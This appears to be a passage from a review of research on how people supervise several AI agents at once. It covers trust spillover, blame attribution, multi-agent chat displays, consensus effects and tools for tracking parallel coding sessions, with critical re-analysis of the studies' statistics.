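The informed students provide better evidence because they had been told which drone was unreliable. They rated it below the others, so the information helped. But Walliser and colleagues report that when one drone was inaccurate, even the informed students rated the accurate drones as less trustworthy, checked classifications more often, spent longer on the photographs and made less accurate decisions.

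Separate reliability information for each agent therefore improved people's ratings more than their decisions. Shaw concludes that even perfect knowledge of each agent's performance may not prevent spillover. The informed students got both the accuracy figures and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which had more effect.

### Different looks and different voices

Another possible remedy is to make the agents seem more distinct. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes an earlier study in which Kluck and colleagues gave some participants four similar drones and others four drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Both groups based their trust on the system as a whole rather than on each drone. Distinct looks helped people follow the cartoon animals in the tracking experiments,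 but people who can tell drones apart can still think of them as a group.

Lopez and colleagues tested voice assistants instead. In their study, 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through an assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. The automation worked perfectly in every room for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, it worked 60% of the time in the living room and perfectly in the other rooms. After each stage, students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100.

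| | One voice, first stage | One voice, second stage | Four voices, first stage | Four voices, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust, average of other rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Use of automation, living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Use of automation, average of other rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

By their final trust ratings, students who heard one voice were better at telling good automation from bad than students who heard four. They rated the perfect rooms 44 points above the faulty living room, compared with 18 points for students with four voices. Lopez and colleagues still count the four voices as a success, because with them trust fell only for the living room. With one voice, trust changed for every room, which they take as a sign of system-wide trust. But trust in the other three rooms rose, which was appropriate because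 those rooms worked perfectly.

The researchers consider this explanation but prefer their own. A control group in which the living room kept working would have helped to decide between the two, because trust in the other rooms may have risen just with practice. They also conclude that the number of voices did not affect how much students used the automation. Average use of the perfect rooms rose only with one voice, which suggests a possible effect, but their test found no reliable difference.

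Time spent with the agents may matter more than how they look or sound. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. People lost trust in that subsystem but not in the others. Lopez and colleagues point out that this work ran over several days, as did another of the few studies to find component-specific trust, while most experiments on the subject last about an hour. They also suggest that time pressure and a heavy workload push people towards system-wide trust. If experience and workload have these effects, spillover should be worst among new supervisors in a hurry, and short laboratory experiments will overstate it for experienced ones.

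### Assuming that the robots finished together

People can also generalise from one agent's progress to another's. *A Visual Analytics Approach to Debugging Cooperative, Autonomous Multi-Robot Systems' Worldviews* (Bae, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) describes a display for teams of robots that share out work among themselves. Each robot had a numbered row with three triangles, one for each scientific task, and each triangle filled in when its task was done. Twelve roboticists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the display to assess three simulated missions.

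One participant saw that robot 3 had completed its scientific tasks and concluded that the others had too, although robot 5's row, in plain view on the same screen, showed unfinished work. The participant later explained that the robots were "working together in tandem", so if one had finished, the rest had as well. The participant had identified robot 3 correctly, and the mistake came from a wrong mental model of how the team worked.

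Two other participants wrongly expected the base station to complete navigation tasks, as every ordinary robot must. They saw its empty squares and reported a failure in all three missions. Bae and colleagues suggest giving the base station its own symbol. All three people who made these mistakes came from outside the team that developed the scheduling software. The study had no comparison display and only 12 participants, so it shows that such mistakes happen but not how often.

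The same display shows how a supervisor can blame the wrong robot. In one mission, robot 5 passed its second scientific task to robot 4, whose radio links were too weak to get the data to the base station in time. The unfinished work appears in robot 5's row because the task belonged to robot 5. A supervisor who reads only that row might try to fix robot 5, when the problem was robot 4's connection. To find the cause, she has to check the timeline, which marks transferred tasks with an asterisk, and then the map of radio links.

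### A naval game with two advisers

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) tests for misplaced blame in a game where each piece of advice comes from a named adviser. The player has an aircraft carrier and five aircraft. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, she has 30 seconds to decide how many aircraft to send to defend her carrier and how many to attack the enemy's. DefenseAI recommends the first number and OffenseAI the second, each using information only from its own region. Once launched, an aircraft lasts at most two minutes and can't fly again.

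The final score is the damage done to the enemy carrier minus the damage to the player's own, and the game displays negative scores as zero. Players could see running scores, but not which decisions had helped or hurt. By the end, a player might have received 14 recommendations and made seven decisions, each of which changed the situation for the next. Researchers who train AI systems by reward use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of working out which of many actions produced a result.

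Parakh and Feigh analysed six games from each of 26 people. They classified every game by how the player divided aircraft between attack and defence and, for balanced players, by when the player launched them. Sending defenders late and gradually scored best. DefenseAI recommended sending them immediately and in batches, so a player who followed it and lost should usually have changed her defence. Parakh and Feigh say the timing of the attack mattered less.

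Parakh and Feigh report that after bad games, players often kept the same defence and switched from attacking early to attacking late. They conclude that players blamed the wrong part of their strategy, and the wrong adviser. Players also shifted more towards defensive strategies after losing by at least four points than after winning by at least four (*p* = 0.043). When the threshold was one point for both losses and wins, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.135).

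The main test of attack timing looks stronger, with a test statistic of 9.18 (*p* = 0.002), but it doesn't measure switching. We can recover the numbers behind it from the published coefficients and standard errors. They cover 27 pairs of consecutive games in which the player kept the same defence:

| Attack in the first game of the pair | First game went badly | First game went well |
|---|---|---|
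| Early | 11 | 4 |
| Late | 2 | 10 |

Early attacks and bad results went together in the table. Games with an early attack went badly 11 times out of 15, and games with a late attack 2 times out of 12. A standard test of association on these four numbers gives exactly 9.18. But the table includes only the first game of each pair, so it can't show what players did next. A second test, which also includes players who made small changes to their defence, has the same form, with figures of 16 out of 24 and 6 out of 23.

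The test of changes in overall strategy (*p* = 0.008) seems to have the same problem. Its numbers add up to about 120 of the 130 possible pairs of games, far too many to all be switches, because many players kept their strategy.

Players may still have switched as often as Parakh and Feigh describe. But if games with early attacks usually ended badly, a player who attacked later after a loss had a sensible reason. The numbers make it less clear that players were correcting the wrong thing, though we can't say that attacking early caused the losses, since players chose their own timing and some games were harder than others.

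Even a real switch wouldn't show which agent the player blamed. Attack and defence draw on the same five aircraft, so delaying the attack leaves more for defence. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players may have attributed their losses to weak defence and held aircraft in reserve. Such a player would have identified the right problem but chosen a poor solution, without necessarily blaming OffenseAI.

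In a questionnaire after each game, players rated their trust in each adviser from 1 to 5, said whether either had made a completely incorrect suggestion, and described what they would do differently. Parakh and Feigh did not analyse these answers, and they list this as a limitation. Comparing each player's answers with the record of the advice would show directly whether people blamed the adviser that had misled them.

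Half of the 26 players also saw a confidence score with each recommendation. The researchers analysed both groups together, so they don't report the score's effect. Questionnaire answers are also hard to compare across the groups, because players who saw scores were asked whether an adviser had been wrong "with high confidence", while the others were asked only whether it had been wrong.

The scores might not have helped, because they were based on the probability the adviser's program gave to its chosen action, and a badly trained program can give a high probability to a bad action. The experiment also used poorly trained advisers in the easy games and well-trained ones in the harder games. Players could therefore win despite bad advice and lose despite better advice, so the final game score was a poor guide to the quality of either adviser.

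### Explaining the agents to the supervisor

If people misjudge agents because they don't understand how the team works, explaining it should help. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) tested this with 80 people in four groups of 20. Each person decided where to put food and a generator in a city after a storm. One agent recommended a place for the food and another a place for the generator. Each agent also gave the person a map combining the flooded areas with the areas closed to relief teams.

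For half the participants, the agents processed this information the same way and showed identical maps, which were wrong in 6 of the 12 tasks. For the other half, the agents conflicted and took turns showing a wrong map. Within each half, one group was told how the agents handled the information and what errors to expect.

When the agents conflicted, people without the explanation made better decisions on average. They also took longer and opened the maps more often, probably because the conflict made them more cautious. People with the explanation reported less effort and accepted more of the agents' suggestions, but they were no better at choosing which ones to accept. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the explanation gave them an "illusion of understanding" at first.

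The researchers expect the explanation to help more with practice. People who had it improved by about 1.0 percentage point per task, which was statistically significant, while people without it improved by about 0.6, which was not. But each figure has a margin of about 0.4, so the two rates could easily be the same. When the agents agreed, the explanation did not affect the quality of decisions.

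When the agents conflicted, people who had no explanation reported more frequent errors by the food agent than people who had one, although the two agents were equally competent. Narayanan and Feigh take this as a sign that people without a good model of the team may judge equally competent agents differently. The evidence is thin, because participants rated each agent on seven scales, which gives 14 comparisons between the groups, and only this one was significant. If the scales were independent and the explanation had no effect, at least one of the 14 comparisons would still be significant about half the time.

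So an explanation can make supervising easier without improving the supervisor's judgements. It might work better if it showed her what to check, such as the places where the two maps differ.

### When generalising is reasonable

Trust spillover is a mistake only if one agent's errors carry no information about another. Shaw suggests that trusting each component separately may be more accurate only when the agents do different things. In the oxygen-mask survey, a passenger might reasonably suspect that an airline whose masks drop by mistake is also careless about its landing gear. The informed students in the drone study were less justified in losing trust in the other three drones, because they knew those drones were always right.

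How far a supervisor should generalise from one agent to another depends on what they share and how much she has seen of each. Suppose the red drone has been right in all 20 of its detections and the blue drone in 7 out of 10. Laplace's rule gives a rough estimate of reliability by adding one success and one failure to the record, so that a short run of successes doesn't count as certainty. Red's record alone gives 21/22, or about 95%. If both drones have the same software and cameras and do the same work, the supervisor can pool their records, which gives 28/32, or about 88%. Even with full pooling, blue's mistakes should lower her estimate for red by only about eight percentage points.

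She can also use the pattern of errors to judge whether pooling makes sense. If the three errors were equally likely to fall anywhere among the 30 detections, all three would be blue's only about 3% of the time. That suggests a cause specific to blue, such as a dirty lens. If red had made one of the three errors, a shared fault would be more plausible. To judge this, she needs to know each agent's own record and which model and data sources it uses. A display could show both, but none of these experiments tested one that did.

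Sometimes a supervisor should act on the whole group even if she still trusts most of its members. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only when every subsystem works. If one fails, the supervisor should stop them all, but she has no reason to think the others have become less reliable.

Agreement between agents is also less reassuring when they share sources. When Narayanan and Feigh's agents worked in the same way, their two maps always matched, even in the six tasks where both were wrong, so comparing the maps would not have revealed the errors. Similarly, a supervisor who doubts one agent's figure may get the same wrong answer from a second agent that reads the same database.

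## A chat assistant made of several agents

A user can't judge whether two agents share a fault unless she knows there are two. In a chat window she may not know, because an assistant such as Microsoft Copilot can pass a request to several specialised agents and return a single reply. Rapp and colleagues imagined a delivery manager who could not tell which agents had worked on her report. They tried to solve this problem with avatars, small pictures that show what each agent is good at, and compared them with written explanations in a working assistant. This is the closest anyone has come to testing how people treat several agents as one in chat, although the researchers did not count how often users named the wrong agent.

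### Pictures of an agent's job

With help from 12 other researchers, Rapp and colleagues drew ten avatars, each for a common office task. They also drew an eleventh with no speciality. All are grey, faceless figures, and the ten specialists have colourful props. The idea generator has a light bulb in a thought bubble, the fact finder holds a magnifying glass over a book, and the analyst points at charts.

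The researchers recruited 100 people online and analysed the answers of 91. Each person saw the avatars one at a time and rated whether they agreed that each seemed to represent expertise in each of the ten tasks, from −1 (strongly disagree) to +1 (strongly agree). Six of the ten avatars conveyed a distinct expertise, meaning that people rated them significantly higher for one task than for all nine others. Those six tasks were generating ideas, finding facts, teaching a topic, analysing data, giving guidance and checking work against rules.

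The other four avatars can mislead users. The summariser holds several documents in one hand and a shorter one in the other, but people rated it higher for improving a text (0.58) than for summarising (0.51). The avatar for improving a text holds one document marked F and another marked A, but people rated it higher for checking (0.50) than for improving (0.31). A user whose assistant included both could easily mistake the summariser for the agent that improves texts.

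People rated each avatar separately, so even the six successful ones might still be confused with one another. A user who wants to know which agent did an analysis has to compare them. For analysis, the analyst scored 0.65, the idea generator 0.51 and the fact finder 0.47, and all three appeared together in the next study. A better test would be to show people the avatars side by side and ask which one had done a particular piece of work.

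### Four displays for the same agents

For the second study, Rapp and colleagues built an assistant with four specialists, for ideas, facts, teaching and analysis, and a fifth agent for small talk and error messages. They recruited 124 people and analysed data from 121. Each person used only one of four displays to do four tasks, such as deciding which of two features a company should keep developing for its environmental app. The researchers then interviewed 20 of them, five per display, and asked whether the assistant had felt like one chat partner or several.

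| Display | What the user saw | People | One chat partner or several? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | A box above the reply naming the agents used | 31 | Mostly one |
| Detailed text | A box above the reply naming the agents and what each was for | 32 | Some said several, others one |
| Merged avatar | One picture combining the agents' props, beside a single reply | 28 | Rarely a strong sense of several |
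| Separate avatars | Each agent's avatar beside its own contribution | 30 | The clearest sense of several |

In the questionnaires, however, satisfaction with the explanations, change in trust and workload did not differ significantly between the displays (every *p* value was above .10). The Bayes factors were all below 0.50, so the data were at least twice as likely if the displays made no difference as if they did. For workload, the factors ranged from 0.05 to 0.22, which makes the data roughly 5 to 20 times as likely if there was no difference. This is fairly good evidence that avatars don't make the work feel harder, and it is also evidence against the researchers' prediction that avatars would make it feel easier.

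In the interviews, one person who saw the short text felt like they were "talking to the same person", even though a box above each reply named the agents. People who saw the merged avatar noticed the props but often treated them as decoration, and one thought the light bulb meant that the reply contained new ideas. The detailed text made some people aware of several agents, but one person who saw it still felt there was only one because the tone was always about the same. This fits research on source memory, in which people struggle to tell apart sources that leave similar impressions.

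When the agents had separate avatars, one person described choosing between a data analyst's perspective and a general summary. Another would have gone straight to the answer beside the ideas avatar for fresh ideas. But some people who saw the separate avatars still thought of the assistant as a single entity with "different personalities".

### Why the ratings and the interviews disagree

The questionnaires and the interviews covered different things. On the satisfaction scale, participants rated whether the cues were complete, detailed and useful, and whether they understood how the system came up with a response. On the trust scale, they rated whether the system was reliable, predictable and fast. Neither scale had an item about how many agents there were or which one did what, so a participant who mistook the five agents for one could sincerely answer that she understood the system. Each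 participant also saw only one display and had nothing to compare it with.

The tasks also gave people little reason to care about the explanations. Participants had to choose between app features and justify their choice, but never had to find or correct an agent that had made a mistake. Rapp and colleagues suggest that professionals whose jobs depend on the answers might give the explanations more attention.

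The interviews did ask about the number of agents, but five people per display is very few. Suppose half of all users would take the assistant for one agent whichever display they had. In a group of five, at least four would say "one" about 19% of the time, and this would happen in at least one of the four groups about 56% of the time. Rapp and colleagues don't report how many people in each group gave each answer, so we can't tell how far the pattern exceeds what chance would produce.

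People who saw separate avatars also received several replies where everyone else received one, and one participant was "totally confused" by this at first. The separate replies alone may have suggested several agents, even without the avatars. An experimenter could test this by giving everyone separate replies and varying whether each one had an avatar, a plain name or no label.

Someone could also see the separate avatars as a team of chat partners and still do no better than guessing which one did what. The researchers could have measured attribution accuracy by asking, after each task, which agent had supplied a particular fact or idea.

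### A role label on every step

In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, the communication researchers Jang and Sundar argue that people's trust in an AI system depends on whom they see as the source of its actions. A user who thinks the system is just carrying out her own goals is less likely to question what it does. If she mistakes several agents for one, she can't tell whether a result came from the coordinating agent, a sub-agent or an outside database. She may also be unaware of any disagreement between the agents.

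The proposed labels for each step use four roles. A Converser talks with the user, a Curator selects and ranks information, a Co-Author helps a person write something, and a Creator writes for a broad audience. For a product launch, a Co-Author might help draft a pitch to a journalist, and a Creator might write the press release. The user might check a Curator's sources and read a Co-Author's draft to see whether it says what she meant.

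A label like this is an adjacent explanation, but unlike an event-action pair, it leaves out what prompted the action. Jang and Sundar's examples show only the role, so a user with two Curators could not tell them apart unless the label also included a name. An agent can also change roles during a task, and the role then identifies the kind of work but not which agent did it.

Jang and Sundar did not test the labels. They point out that ChatGPT's agent mode already shows more steps than people can review, and labeling each one would not shorten the list. The closest evidence is from Rapp and colleagues' detailed text, which named the agents and their purposes. Some people ignored it, and one was unsure whether it was the reply or information about the agent. A short label on each step may work better than a block of text above the reply.

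Users may also trust an agent more than it deserves because it has a specialist's title, which Jang and Sundar call the authority heuristic. One person interviewed by Rapp and colleagues trusted answers more when the box mentioned an agent for factual information. But the assistant's agents all ran on the same language model, so the title wasn't evidence that that agent knew more facts than the others.

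### When agreement looks like confirmation

Showing users the separate agents creates another risk, because users may treat agreement between them as independent confirmation. Jang and Sundar call this the consensus heuristic. Rapp and colleagues studied an assistant whose agents all used one language model. One person who saw the agents as separate avatars said that "if all the angles check out", the answer is probably true.

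A calculation shows how much agreement loses its value when agents share sources. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so a unanimous answer is right

0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 93% of the time.

If they all repeat the same source, they always agree, and a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time. If they repeat the same source on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, the figure is

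(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.343) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37) ≈ 76%.

So partial copying is enough to remove most of the benefit, and the user can't see from the replies how much copying there was.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people treat agreement between agents as evidence. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Song, Tan and colleagues had just over 90 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The scripted arguments were the same in every group, and only the number of agents changed. When the agents opposed a participant's view, people with three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while people with one agent moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents did not shift opinions reliably more than one did, perhaps because people felt pushed and resisted.

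People felt more pressure to agree with several agents than with one, and one participant compared the group to a high-school clique. They did not report significantly more acceptance of what the agents said as evidence ("informational influence"), nor did they find the arguments more convincing. When the agents disagreed with them, 32% found the arguments convincing with one agent, 27% with three and 36% with five. Song and colleagues conclude that the agents changed minds through social pressure, and that people did not see the agents' agreement as a sign of accuracy.

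If that held generally, the consensus heuristic would be less of a worry, but the study is weak evidence that it does. With about 30 people per group, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. One question about informational influence asked whether the agents' opinion had influenced the participant's decision, and someone who gave in to pressure could truthfully say yes. The topics were matters of opinion, whereas a supervisor usually wants to know whether something is true.

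In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people chat with three agents about a factual claim and a question of values. On the factual claims, people changed their opinions more when all three agents opposed them from the start than when the agents switched to opposing them one at a time. Midway through the chat, people who faced three opponents from the start were also more confident than those who faced one. The differences were smaller and less consistent on questions of values. People with three opponents probably also read more opposing arguments than people with one, a difference Song and colleagues had avoided by keeping the arguments the same.

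Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used questions with known answers. In the first of its two studies, 260 people each made 50 predictions about one topic, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and could change each answer after getting advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was right on exactly 70% of the cases. People with three advisers were right more often than people with one when predicting income (73.7% against 70.6%) and whether someone would want a second date (medians of 68% and 64%). Having three advisers did not reliably improve predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. People with five advisers did not do significantly better than people with one on any of the three topics.

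Consensus among three advisers had a large effect on whether people followed them:

| Topic | Kept a right answer when all three advisers were wrong | Kept a right answer when two of three were wrong | Switched to the right answer when all three gave it | Switched to the right answer when two of three gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
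| Second date | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting adviser helped people keep right answers but also made them less likely to correct wrong ones. It is reasonable for people to follow a unanimous panel more often if its members make different mistakes, but they may wrongly do the same with agents that share a source.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from a single AI system, which combined an assessment based on photos with one based on specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. People who could see that the assessments agreed followed the advice more than people who saw only the combined result. Seeing a conflict did not change people's decisions. The result shows that visible agreement can persuade people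 even when it is unrelated to accuracy, though they might react differently to separate agents with names than to parts of one system.

Some people look for agreement between agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a developer who gives two agents the same prompt and feels more confident when they report similar things. This check is much more useful if the agents use different models and sources.

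Lee and Lee suggest making this difference visible by showing whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and by pointing out when they reuse the same evidence. Jang and Sundar similarly propose "coordination explanations" of whether the agents worked independently and how the system settled disagreements. Mishra and colleagues would show the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explain what the conflict means for reliability. All of these proposals are untested. For the delivery manager, a note that both agents took their figures from the same sales table would be more useful than giving each agent its own avatar.

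### One voice or several

Designers can avoid much of this by having the user talk only to a coordinating agent, which divides up the work and reports back. *From Conversation to Orchestration* (Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this design as increasingly popular and says it spares users the effort of managing several agents. The design also removes the social pressure of a group and the temptation to judge an answer by how many agents agree with it.

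Merging may do no harm if the coordinator is good. If the delivery manager says that a figure in her chart is wrong, the coordinator can send the correction to the agent that calculated it, without her needing to know that this agent exists.

Users often seem to like having one voice. *One Agent Too Many* (Clarke, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) compared assistants that hide the other agents with ones that let users choose an agent. People significantly preferred the assistants that hid the agents for both usability and performance, although this research grew out of an earlier generation of assistants such as Siri and Alexa. In *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (2025), people discussed academic papers with either one agent or several, and made fewer negative comments about the single agent even though the prompts were identical. A single agent's comments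 may be easier to follow because the reader doesn't have to adjust to different styles and fields.

One reason to show every agent is that coordinators can fail too. Schömbs and colleagues imagine someone selling goods online through a team of agents. The pricing agent misreads a competitor's discount and sets prices too low, the negotiation agent offers buyers even steeper discounts, and the sales agent advertises the low prices. If the coordinator overlooks or hides the error, the seller sees her profits fall but can't trace the drop to the pricing agent. If she can reach the other agents only through the coordinator, they may also keep selling while it passes on her order to stop.

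People who build these systems worry about similar failures. Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who had built or experimented with teams of agents. They described errors that grew as one agent passed them to the next. One employee wanted to see the agents interact in something like a group chat, or in a diagram of how information flowed between them. Employees in technical jobs wanted detailed control, while the others preferred simpler oversight and more guidance.

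Several of these employees thought of the agents as a team of experts. One compared them to a business whose front office deals with customers while its back office does work the customers don't see. Someone who thinks of the system this way can talk to a single agent and still know that there are others. But these employees knew about the other agents because they had worked on such systems. Most of Rapp and colleagues' interviewees with the short text did not realise there were several agents, even when the screen named them.

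Neither the case for one voice nor the case for several has strong evidence. The studies in favour of one voice measured what people preferred or complained about, and people can like using an assistant because they don't see its problems. The case for several voices rests mostly on imagined failures and a few interviews. A fair test would plant a fault in one agent, give some people a single voice and others the separate agents, and measure how quickly each group got the fault corrected.

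The better choice probably depends on what the user can do about a particular agent. A user who can only ask for a better answer gains little from knowing which agent produced the last one. But if she can rewrite an agent's instructions, cut off its access to a database or reject its part of the work, she needs to know which agent to act on. Programmers are often in this position, even when one session coordinates the others.

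Schömbs and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the user normally talks to the coordinator but can look at the agents underneath when she needs to. To keep this manageable, the interface could describe groups of agents, such as "the finance team", instead of every member. The user still has to know when to look. The coordinator could alert her when a step fails or two agents disagree, but it can't warn her about an error it has missed.

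## Programmers who run several coding agents at once

A programmer with three coding agents usually has three windows open. For example, one agent builds a new page for a website, another looks for a bug on the server, and the third writes tests. Each conversation, called a session, has its own log, code changes and questions. The windows often look alike, and the replies sound the same. Suppose the agent looking for the bug asks whether it may delete some old records, and the programmer types "yes" into another agent's window. That agent may treat her answer as permission for something else, while the first agent keeps waiting.

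Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who work this way, all from the researchers' own organisation at Microsoft and half of them research interns. On average, the developers estimated that 45% of their coding involved several sessions at once. They did this mostly to avoid sitting idle while one agent worked. Each developer's usual maximum was between three and eight sessions, though one handed small jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. Long and colleagues don't say how many of the developers lost track of which session was working on which feature, or how often.

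The developers had invented their own ways to cope. Ten of the 14 arranged their screens to show every session at once, although the windows were sometimes too small to read properly. The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. Seven kept text files recording what a session had decided and done, and one of the seven kept a separate file for each task. Eleven divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. To see whether an agent was still busy, the developers watched for a spinning symbol to stop, and they sometimes found that a session had been waiting for an answer all along.

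### Linking a session to its task

After these interviews, Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a tool that runs beside the developer's usual windows. Each of its three parts records which session belongs to which task.

In the planning view, the developer pastes in her tickets (written requests for changes to the software). A language model identifies which tickets depend on others and which would change the same file, then suggests how to divide them among agent windows. In Long and colleagues' example, one ticket fixes how a list splits into pages and another adds a way to export it. Both change the file tickets.py, so the tool suggests doing them one after the other. This prevents conflicting edits and means that only one ticket at a time can account for a change to that file.

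When the developer accepts the plan, the tool writes a command and an opening prompt for each agent. The command starts the agent's session, and the prompt links that session to its task and window number. Each agent works in its own folder. The developer runs the commands and pastes the prompts herself, so she could put a prompt in the wrong window.

The run logger then saves each session's activity at three levels of detail: the full record, a medium-length account of decisions and progress, and a one-line summary. The interviewed developer who could not find earlier instructions could have used the logger to open the account for that task instead of searching through windows.

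The dashboard has a row for each agent window and columns for finished, running and upcoming tasks. Each task has a card that shows its status, the files the agent has touched and a one-line summary. If the agent asks a question, hits an error or produces no output for too long, the card blinks yellow and shows the reason. A button on the card opens that agent's window. When an agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green, but the task does not count as done until the developer has checked it.

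The card is an adjacent explanation, and the button spares the programmer from matching cards to windows, as she would have to with a separate dashboard. If she reads a card on one screen and then reaches for a window on another without using the button, she still has to match them herself.

### What the experiment measured

Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers, nearly all of whom were still learning to run agents in parallel. Before the test, 11 of them said they found it hard to keep track of what each agent was doing. Each developer worked on two small projects, a dating app and a shopping app, and had 20 minutes to complete six tickets in each. They used ParallelPilot for one project and ordinary windows of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for the other. The researchers varied the order and which tool was used for which project.

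| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "Keeping track of every agent took a lot of effort" | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| "I was constantly context-switching" | 3.81 | 2.25 |
| "I noticed when an agent finished, stalled or needed me" | 3.63 | 6.19 |
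| "I had a clear picture of overall progress" | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| "I knew what each agent was working on" | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| "I felt in control of the agents" | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| "When I stepped in, it redirected the agent" | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The statements are shortened, and developers rated them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

With ParallelPilot, developers completed 63% more tickets per minute and ran about one more agent at their busiest. They also reported that tracking agents took much less effort and that they switched between them less. The gains in control and in redirecting agents were small and not statistically significant.

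Long and colleagues don't give standardised effect sizes, but we can estimate them from the *p* values. Because 16 people each tried both versions, dividing the *t* statistic implied by each *p* value by √16 gives the average change in standard deviations of the individual changes. Tickets per minute rose by about 0.9 standard deviations (*p* = 0.003). Tracking effort, context switching, noticing when an agent needed help and the picture of overall progress each changed by more than 1 (all *p* < 0.001). Knowing what each agent was working on rose by about 0.55 (*p* = 0.044), and the feeling of control by about 0.2 (*p* = 0.414).

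The study's closest measure of session confusion is the rating for knowing what each agent was working on. This rating improved much less than the one for overall progress, and after a correction for the number of tests, the gain narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance (0.057, against a limit of 0.05). The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from almost nothing to about two points. One developer expected to focus less on each agent with ParallelPilot and more on overall progress. The pilots in *FleetScape* similarly kept a good idea of how the mission was going after they had lost track of individual drones. The ratings may understate ParallelPilot's benefit, because developers ran more agents when they used it and so had more to keep apart.

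This is still only a self-rating, so mix-ups that developers didn't notice would not lower it. The study has no direct count of how often people confused sessions, although the researchers recorded the screens and could have counted the instructions that developers typed into the wrong window. They could also have paused the work and asked developers which agent was handling a particular ticket. In interviews after the test, they asked whether the tool helped people remember what each session was doing, but they don't report how many said it did.

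The faster work isn't good evidence of less confusion either, because ParallelPilot also planned the work for developers, and a five-minute video taught them how to supervise agents before they used it. Developers who reported the largest gains in planning and dividing the work tended to gain the most in tickets per minute (a correlation of 0.62). Those who reported larger gains in monitoring tended to feel more efficient, but did not reliably complete more tickets. These correlations are rough because there were only 16 people, but they suggest that better plans increased speed more than better tracking did. The researchers confirmed that the code contained the required changes but did not measure how well developers had checked it.

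People were much better at noticing that an agent needed them, but they didn't feel more in control. One possible reason, which Long and colleagues point out, is that knowing an agent is stuck doesn't tell a developer how to help it. Two developers also said that their usual switching between windows had made them work out again what each agent was doing, which fixed it in their memory. That fits Oksama and Hyönä's model, in which people have to keep refreshing their knowledge of which object is where. A developer who relies on the dashboard for this may know less about her sessions when the dashboard is out of sight or wrong. The experiment didn't test this, and its 20-minute blocks gave people little time to forget. It was also too small to rule out a gain in people's sense of control, since the confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 1.3.

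### Names and status marks

Other evidence on how programmers keep sessions apart comes from product documentation and programmers' own accounts, which describe what people do but don't compare it with alternatives.

The simplest practice is to name each session after its job. A tutorial from Zellij (2026), a program that divides a terminal (a window for typed commands) into panes, recommends renaming an agent's pane after giving the agent its task. The name then appears in every notification from that agent, so the programmer doesn't have to search her panes to find out which agent has finished. *Parallel Agents*, part of the documentation for the code editor Zed, describes a sidebar that lists sessions by project, each with a title, a status and the agent program running it.

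*Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes a more elaborate scheme. Groth runs a small software company alone and used to try to remember which agent was working on which part of the code so that two would not overlap. He began to put an emoji in front of each session's title to show the type of work, such as a bug symbol before "Fix Library sync". A coloured circle showed whether the session was ready for his decision, needed an answer or was stuck. He later dropped the circles because the app he used already showed each session's state. Like colours assigned to groups of drones, the emojis help him find the bug fixes, but he has to read the titles to tell one bug fix from another.

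Tools increasingly name sessions themselves. *Agent view in Claude Code* introduces a single screen for all of a programmer's background sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The screen is meant to replace terminal tabs and an "overloaded mental ledger" of what to do next. According to Anthropic's documentation, each session has a row with a name, a symbol for its state and a one-line summary. A small language model writes the name from the programmer's first prompt, and she can change it or give it a colour.

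Some details of this screen should affect how often people pick the wrong session:

- If a session moved to the background has the same name as one already listed, the software adds a number, as in "my-session (2)". The two names then differ about as little as the call signs Qantas 62 and Qantas 652, so renaming one of them is probably worth the trouble.
- By default the rows are grouped by state, so a session changes position when it starts waiting or finishes. A programmer who remembers a session by its place in the list could choose the wrong one. She can group the rows by folder instead, which should keep each session under the same heading.
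- To answer an agent, she selects its row and types in a panel that shows the agent's question above the reply box. If she types in the main box at the bottom, the software starts a new session, so an answer typed there does not reach the wrong existing agent.
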